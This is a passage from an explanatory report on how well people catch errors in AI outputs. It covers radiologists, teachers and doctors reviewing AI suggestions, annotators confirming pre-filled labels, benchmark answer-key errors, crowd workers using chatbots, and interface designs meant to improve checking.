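The report led to a congressional inquiry. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica quoted, a committee's chair cited separate figures on prior authorisations, which are requests for approval before treatment. About 80% of the denials in those figures were overturned. If Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, she wrote, patients were probably paying for care that their insurance should have covered. The 80% isn't the error rate for the 300,000 claims, because it comes from a different kind of decision and patients are more likely to challenge denials that look wrong. Cigna itself had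 little way of knowing that error rate, because so few appeals were expected and no one was opening the files.

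## Errors that experts miss while looking at the evidence

Errors also get past reviewers who look at the evidence, unlike Cigna's doctors, who reportedly approved denials without opening the files. A radiologist reviewing an AI system's reading of a scan has the scan on her screen, and a teacher reviewing a suggested grade has the student's work in front of him. The checking rate *v* is then close to 100%, so an error can pass only at a later step. The reviewer either doesn't recognise it (a failure in *d*) or recognises it and lets it stand (a failure in *a*).

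### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

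| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still rated over half of these mammograms incorrectly.

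The last column combines the first two, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying all of them, and the most experienced did only about as well as if they had.

Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so we don't know how accurate the same radiologists would have been alone. Correct suggestions probably helped them, which would account for part of the 60-percentage-point gap, so AI didn't necessarily lower anyone's accuracy by that much.

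In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. It's hard to say whether the high error rate made the effect larger or smaller. Radiologists who notice that an aid is often wrong should trust it less, so a more accurate system might mislead them more often when it does fail. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

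### When experience helps

Newer studies have compared the same radiologists with and without a real AI system. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, half of which included a false alarm from the AI.

Without the AI, the three least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked vessels as certainly normal. With the AI's marks, they did so for only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for false alarms instead of nine. The three most experienced readers rated 63% as certainly normal both times. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

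Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar difference between junior and senior radiology trainees. The 20 trainees read written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was badly wrong, junior trainees' share of correct recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while senior trainees' share fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

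*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme. They read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Although the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, they caught fewer of these cancers when they used the AI. The median reader caught 71% (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

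The kind of error may explain why these results differ. When an AI system marks a harmless loop in a blood vessel, a specialist can look at that spot and dismiss it. When it fails to mark a cancer, the specialist has to find the cancer unaided, and the missing mark may be reassuring. The trainees didn't have to search for anything, because their cases described the findings in words. This explanation is a guess from small studies, and it doesn't account for Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists, who often followed suggestions they could have disputed.

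Taib and colleagues also found that readers raised fewer false alarms on 14 cancer-free mammograms when they saw the AI's incorrect marks. They correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI. Simple deference can't explain this, since deferring to the marks would have produced more false alarms. The AI attached a score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with marks scored at 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

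Everyone read with the AI last, so the difference could instead come from readers being more reluctant to flag anything the second time. That would explain why they caught fewer cancers and cleared more normal scans.

Results from deliberately selected errors are also weak evidence of AI's overall effect on screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. Readers who use AI can therefore detect fewer of the cancers it misses and still find more cancers in total.

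### Teachers who had the answers marked for them

The radiologists had to interpret difficult images. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Each teacher also saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 before giving their own.

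The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh, while the rest saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled the suggestion as coming from a colleague or an AI system, and measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Average remaining error, colleague's label | Average remaining error, AI label |
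|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

In the harsh case, the raw averages differed by about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient case, the difference was not statistically significant.

A combined analysis found that the AI label's effect depended on the direction of the mistake. If teachers simply deferred to machines, they should have left more error uncorrected under the AI label in both directions. The result for lenient errors is imprecise on its own, since the data are compatible with anything from 0.63 points less error under the AI label to 0.41 points more. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result.

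Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI grader. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's competence only after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. The effect appeared mainly among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

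The label also seems to have mattered less than the suggestion itself. Even when the grade came from a colleague, teachers removed only about half of the three-point error in the harsh case and about a third in the lenient one. Some teachers may have disagreed with what the study considered a fair grade, for example because they give credit for effort, and no group graded the work without a suggestion. Still, the result fits another experiment Sánchez cites, in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

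The list made the answer almost obvious, so many teachers probably saw that 5 was wrong but were reluctant to move far from it. That would be a failure in *a* more than in *d*. They also had little at stake, since the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study described a more serious form of this reluctance, saying they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

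### Doctors who edited a draft and left the error in

Many US health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts, four of which contained serious errors. In one case, a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem.

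Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least 65% failed to fix each error. So at least 20% of the doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, a catch rate *c* of about one-third. Only one doctor caught all four errors, and 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

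In the simulation, reviewing a draft didn't reliably remove its errors. The results don't show that the drafts caused doctors to miss them, because there was no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, and a tired doctor might overlook the signs of ketoacidosis even without an AI draft. The simulation also used fictitious patients.

### Anchoring and selective search

One explanation for these errors is anchoring, or starting from a suggested answer and adjusting too little. The teachers' grades fit this pattern. So do the aneurysm ratings, because most of the vessels that readers rated more suspicious with the AI were ones they had confidently called normal without it.

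Moving towards an AI system's suggestion can be reasonable. If the system is usually right, its suggestion is evidence, and a trainee who finds only 69% of aneurysms when working alone has good reason to take it seriously. Anchoring is a bias only when the reviewer gives the suggestion more weight than the system's accuracy justifies.

Reading times don't show whether a reader is anchoring on the AI's output. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI cut the average reading time by about 28% for the least experienced readers and 23% for the most experienced, but its false alarms swayed the least experienced readers and not the most experienced.

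People may also look mainly where the AI points, or mainly for evidence that supports its answer. Eye-tracking gives some support for the first. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area around a cancer instead of 4.4. Total reading time didn't change significantly.

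The radiologists became more accurate overall, so this narrower search was an improvement on average. But they can more easily miss cancers that the AI doesn't mark, because spending more time on marked areas leaves less for the rest of the image.

In Taib and colleagues' study, readers looked slightly less at the cancers the AI had missed. Their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times per second without it, a difference of less than one pause over 25 seconds.

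*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as concluding that reduced search led to the missed cancers. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to account for a drop from 71% to 39%. An average across the whole image could hide a larger reduction at the cancer itself, but readers may also have looked at the cancers and judged them differently.

### Looking without noticing

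People can also open the right evidence and fail to take it in. Skitka's experiment couldn't detect this, but two later experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system could. Participants trained for hours, then worked with an automated aid that diagnosed faults for them. They had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew what each person had opened.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 42 people worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen people followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 people working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 24 people caught the error. Even if all of them had opened every necessary reading too, 11 of the 35 people who did so,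 or 31%, still missed the error.

The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before. This fits the idea that the people who missed it were looking at the readings without really checking them. But noticing the error could also have caused the extra time, since a reading that doesn't make sense takes longer to think about.

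In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested directly whether 88 engineering students were aware of the evidence they had looked at. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had followed the aid, and six of them hadn't opened all the evidence. The other five had, but four of those seemed largely unaware of what they had looked at, so at most one student saw that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

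Eleven people are too few to estimate how common each failure is, but the result shows a weakness in click logs, which are otherwise the best record of checking. A log would show a complete check for all five of these students, even though looking at the evidence didn't help four of them.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also reject correct AI advice, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists rating mammograms disagreed with about 18% of the correct suggestions. If they behaved the same way with an AI system that was right about 950 mammograms out of 1,000, they would get about 168 ratings wrong by disagreeing with correct suggestions and only about 27 wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The 168 errors might still do less harm, because some could be only one step away from the correct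 rating on the scale.

Other experiments confirm that people don't follow AI blindly. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they noticed some of its errors but also rejected a quarter of its good advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, only 25 of 150 people accepted an AI system's wrong assessment of whether someone was guilty. Some of them had judged the case before seeing its assessment, an arrangement that a later section covers.

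Low use of AI output doesn't always mean that reviewers rejected it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their AI-drafted replies. But 80% of the messages received no reply, so many of the unused drafts may have been for messages that didn't need a reply.

Doctors may lose more by underusing good advice when the task is open-ended. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4 (now an old model), worked through complex written cases. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

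In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of their chances to adopt a correct one. Agreement from an AI system can therefore make people less willing to accept a correction, even one from AI.

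## Confirming labels and answers that a machine filled in

Some reviewers spend all their time checking small AI suggestions, one after another. Developers need large sets of labelled examples to train AI systems and sets of answered questions to test them. They used to pay people, called annotators, to write the labels from scratch. With **pre-annotation**, a machine fills in each label or value first, and the annotator confirms or corrects it. For example, an AI system might outline every pedestrian in a street photograph, and the annotator would then fix any wrong outlines.

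Pre-annotation is attractive because it is fast. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, whose experiment follows, write that it can cut weeks of work to days, and that reviewed labels can be more accurate than the AI's own. But an annotator reviewing the AI's labels can leave a wrong value in place (undercorrection) or change a right one (overcorrection). Either mistake can spread, because developers use the finished labels to build and test later models.

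### Ten figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a claim about it, such as that a company's "Scope 3" emissions (those from its supply chain, excluding purchased electricity) were 533 tonnes in 2020. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

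Each annotator saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions last. The results cover the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. A random half of the annotators had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. Separately, a random half could win a bonus for accuracy.

Annotators who had to type a value marked fewer figures as incorrect, possibly because accepting a figure took one click and rejecting it took a search through the table. They accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer correct ones, and overall they handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, against 66% for the others (p = 0.028). Accuracy didn't differ in a model that adjusted for annotators' characteristics and the time they took.

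The extra step may have had two effects, which could explain the mixed result. Some people may have let an error stand because they didn't want to look up the replacement, which is a failure of correction (*a*). Others may have looked for a better value, failed to find one and realised that the AI's figure was right. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge the figures and correct them, so that whoever judges a figure gains nothing by accepting it. That should remove the first effect, but it might also remove the second. The experiment scored only whether people flagged the wrong figures, not whether the replacements they typed were right.

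The kind of error mattered far more than the extra typing. Annotators caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one BlackBerry table, the AI's figure was correct, but annotators had to know two ways of accounting for electricity to tell, and only 21% left it unchanged.

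### Attitudes, first impressions and a small bonus

A week before the task, some of the annotators answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. These answers predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with less favourable views of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures.

The test favoured sceptics, so its results are not a good reason for organisations to hire them. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Sceptics changed more correct figures than enthusiasts did, and might have done worse than them if the AI had been right 95% of the time. The researchers also had attitude data for fewer than half of the annotators, and they couldn't assign attitudes at random.

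Whether the AI's first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Perhaps three examples are too few to change anyone's opinion of AI, or perhaps people judged each table on its merits. The second explanation fits the time they spent, an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. The result doesn't rule out complacency in longer jobs, because ten tables give people little time to become complacent.

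The bonus had no meaningful effect either, but it was a weak test of whether pay matters. It was £0.75 on top of a fee of £1.95, and only the most accurate 10% of annotators received it. A typical annotator could therefore expect 7.5p on average, or less than a penny per table, and checking one more figure carefully would hardly change her chance of getting the bonus. Annotators may also have been trying hard already but lacked the knowledge to spot the rule-breaking figures, in which case a larger bonus wouldn't have helped much. A later section covers other incentives.

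Every annotator saw AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been more accurate reading the tables unaided.

### Labels that have no single right answer

Unlike emissions figures, many labels are a matter of interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied such labels with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, and it did include a group without AI suggestions. The main material was 200 quotes from recorded conversations in New York about COVID-19. Annotators chose which of 20 themes each quote mentioned, such as mistrust of vaccines or help from civic organisations. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

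Some annotators saw only the quote, while others also saw themes suggested by GPT-4. One group saw the suggestions as a line of text, a second saw them identified in the text as coming from AI, and a third saw them already highlighted in the interface.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Annotators without them averaged 54 seconds per quote, while the groups with them took between 66 and 79 seconds. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking whether the suggestions were helpful, so the difference doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Anyone who adopts pre-annotation for its speed has reason to measure the saving on their own task, because reading a suggestion and weighing it against a difficult quote also takes time.

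Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as annotators who didn't (the overall failure rate was 11.6%). These questions were too easy to detect a subtle change in understanding.

The labels themselves changed a great deal:

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
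| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last row, from the group that saw suggestions as plain text, shows how this could mislead a researcher. Without suggestions, hardly anyone in the New York conversations seemed to have based a health decision on data. When the same recordings were labeled with suggestions, this appeared to be one of the more common personal motives in the collection.

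Testing an AI system against labels that it helped to produce also inflates its score. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against the labels people chose after seeing its suggestions. The score for Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, though neither model had improved.

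The reviewed labels depended heavily on what the machine had proposed, even though people were free to reject every suggestion. These results don't establish that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes that tired people missed. The annotators were also crowd workers with no special knowledge of the subject, and experts or people from the communities in the recordings might have rejected more of the suggestions.

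### When agreement stops being evidence

People who run labelling projects often judge quality by how often annotators agree. This makes sense when annotators work separately. If two people read the same messy table and both write down 533, they probably read it correctly, since two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong number.

Agreement between two people doesn't show that a value is right if both saw the same machine suggestion. If both see "533" already filled in and click "correct" without looking, they agree perfectly, but the value is exactly as reliable as the machine that supplied it. High agreement could therefore mean that both checked carefully or that neither checked at all. *Bias in the Loop* notes that studies reporting good results from pre-annotation have often relied on agreement, and cites earlier work in which errors were more systematic with pre-annotation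 than without it.

Adding annotators doesn't necessarily help. The next table uses the error rates that Beck and colleagues measured to show what would happen if five such annotators checked each figure and the majority decided. The calculation assumes that the annotators decide independently and are all equally likely to get a given figure wrong.

| AI's suggested figure | One annotator gets it wrong | Majority of five gets it wrong |
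|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 18% | 4% |
| From the wrong year or scope | 23% | 8% |
| Breaks a rule of the task | 69% | 82% |
| Correct but looks wrong (BlackBerry) | 79% | 93% |

Voting removes most of the errors that an individual annotator usually catches. But when most annotators are wrong, voting makes the result worse, and the approval of several people makes it look more trustworthy. A machine's suggestion can cause most annotators to be wrong. If 40% of annotators would choose a wrong label unprompted, a majority vote of five would choose it about 32% of the time. If the suggestion raises that 40% to 60%, the vote would choose it about 68% of the time. Voting therefore increases the machine's influence on the final labels.

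A better test is to have other annotators label a sample without seeing the machine's suggestions, then compare their labels with the reviewers' labels. This costs more, but it would show whether reviewers correct the machine's labels or just accept them. For subjective labels, someone would still have to decide which set is better.

### Test questions with wrong answers

Audits of finished datasets show errors that reviewers missed. The best-documented example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard set of questions for comparing AI models. It has 2,500 very difficult questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Experts wrote the questions and answers, so the reviewers weren't checking AI output. Their job was still similar to an annotator's, because they had to judge answers that someone else had supplied.

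The questions went through two rounds of review. Reviewers were instructed to spend three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to solve it if that would take longer. That is enough time to notice unclear wording, but often not enough to check the answer to a question meant to defeat the best AI systems.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, later rechecked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. The figure covers only those two subjects, and an answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right if the paper is wrong.

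Besides hasty review, the way questions were selected probably contributed to the errors. The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed to answer, and a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer, and the models get 80% of the other 95 right. The filter then keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees them. Reviewers of questions filtered this way need to check much more carefully than the quality of the original submissions would suggest.

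A larger audit followed in February 2026, when Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed the questions, several AI models attempted them repeatedly, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

The 73% includes questions where only the notation or the explanation was corrected, as well as unsettled questions, many of which may be fine, so it doesn't measure how much of the benchmark was faulty. The change in models' scores gives a better estimate. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the set, which is close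 to FutureHouse's estimate for two subjects.

However, the auditors used AI models' answers as evidence in deciding which questions were faulty and how to repair them. If the auditors leaned towards those answers, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did, some of the models' gain would come from the models' own influence on the answer key. The auditors also work for Alibaba, which develops its own AI models. They had experts propose repairs separately before settling on one, which should limit any bias, but an audit in which the experts never saw a model's answer would be more convincing.

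### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Paying for human review doesn't guarantee that a human does it. Many researchers recruit annotators and survey participants through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, online marketplaces for short paid tasks, and these workers can paste the task into a chatbot. If the task is to check an AI's answer, one AI system may end up reviewing another while the researchers record a human check.

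Early estimates of how many crowd workers used AI were high. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a text to summarise. They used keystrokes and a program that detects AI writing to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Chatbots summarise well, so these figures are not a good guide to crowd work in general.

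The newest evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 tasks they had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, but it had contributed to an answer in only 1% of the submissions. That share didn't rise noticeably over the three years, although the models improved greatly.

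The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users, or 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Even they seem to have used it on only about 5% or 6% of their tasks. About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the formats annotators mostly work in. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended questions, so it would miss those answers.

The true rate could be higher than 1%, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly, which not all Prolific workers do. The workers donated their histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had little reason to hide anything at the time.

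Workers report using AI on studies much less often than chat histories show. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study, and an indirect method that concealed individual answers gave 14%. Yet 68% of the 408 workers with chat histories had done so at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of them had used AI on a study. Some may have been unwilling to admit it even under the indirect method. Others may have forgotten, since the 408 workers had submitted an average of about 1,750 tasks each and many had used ChatGPT on only a handful. With so many submissions, a few misclassified by the researchers' software could also inflate the 68%. Survey answers also depend on who is asked and how. In another survey of about 800 Prolific users, described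 by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third reported using AI in some of their survey work.

The rate varies even more between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on both marketplaces in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, and nobody could confirm which answers a chatbot had written, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey's open-ended questions may explain why its Prolific figure is higher than the 1% across all kinds of task.

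Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that anyone in it had. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the answers, so stopping workers from using a chatbot doesn't ensure that they do the work carefully themselves.

The researchers who pay for these tasks also review the submissions, and they rarely reject any. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. In 60 cases, workers used AI even though the instructions clearly prohibited it, and researchers paid them every time. Yet marketplaces and researchers use past approvals to decide which workers to trust. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rate above 98%, including the Mechanical Turk workers whose answers mostly showed signs of AI.

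## Interface designs that change how much people check

Small changes to an interface can alter how people review AI outputs. In the emissions experiment, annotators who had to type a replacement for each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to click. Designers have tried to improve checking by showing how unsure the AI is, placing evidence beside its answer, or making people think before they can accept it, but some of these designs have made people check less.

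### Showing how unsure the AI is

Chatbot answers often sound equally certain, so readers can't tell which ones need checking. An uncertainty display marks the doubtful ones. It is meant to change the checking rate *v*, ideally by raising it for wrong answers and lowering it for right ones.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three displays on 192 people who didn't work in medicine. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer, and four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these:

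- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the AI's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red

| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
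| Score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly, but the diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it ran web searches on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no display. Their reported link-click rate was lower too, at 31.8% compared with 55.7%. They were also less confident in their own answers. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, since it looked like an assessment of the evidence.

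The link-click figures above, from the paper's main comparison between groups, don't match its breakdown of clicks by whether the AI was right. For the diagram group, the text gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, while the table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. Neither pair averages to the main comparison's 31.8%. The table also gives one estimate an upper limit of 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of questions, so the figures may be average clicks per question. The main comparison and the table both show a large fall in clicks, but its exact size is uncertain.

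Less checking would be fine if people skipped only the right answers, but the evidence that they did is mixed. According to the table, the diagram group searched the web much less than the group with no display when the AI was right (14.8% against 26.5%) and about as often when it was wrong (31.6% against 33.2%). But the diagram group clicked far fewer links even when the AI was wrong. The right and wrong answers came from different questions, and four of each are too few to separate the effect of an error from the effect of the topic.

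Highlighting uncertain words raised people's overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. They agreed more with both its right and wrong answers, and because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If 90% of the answers had been right, the same shift would have raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points. That gain would have come from trusting the AI more, because the highlighting didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People may have thought the unhighlighted words were more reliable than they were.

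The scores were part of the problem. They came from the AI model, and the researchers deliberately left them uncorrected because current models are often overconfident. Better scores might have helped, since Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers, who saw calibrated probabilities, saved effort mainly where the AI was likely to be right. Each display also calculated uncertainty in a different way, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the level of detail, the graphics and the scores. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which uncertainty cues on individual words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down.

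### Showing the evidence beside the answer

A reader who follows an ordinary link has to leave the answer and find the right passage, but a preview saves most of that effort. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* found that students consistently hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, so people may use evidence more when it appears beside the answer.

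Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after people open the evidence. Their AI tool had copied facts from three news articles about threatened animals into a table, and 162 people judged whether each of its 15 entries was right. The entries included where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% were wrong. Depending on the participant's group, a button beside each entry opened the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's wording, or an AI-written explanation.

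The researchers excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the evidence, and replaced people who did this on two or more articles. The results therefore measure how well people detected errors after opening each aid (*d*), but not how often they would use it (*v*).

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
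| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right entries accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them if exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.08). People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others, but they made up for the missed errors by accepting nearly every correct entry.

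This trade-off would appear even better with a more reliable tool. If people behaved the same way when only 5% of entries were wrong, those with the explanation would judge 95% of entries correctly, compared with 90% for those with the full article and 84% for those with the paragraphs. An organisation that tracked only correct judgements would then choose the explanation, even though it lets the most errors through.

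However, the experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The same AI model wrote both the entries and the explanations, and the researchers had asked it to justify every entry, even the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against them anyway. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the entry and explain whether it was correct, so participants often took a justification of the entry for a second opinion. A model that looked for mistakes might help people catch more of them, as the highlighted routes did in the maze studies.

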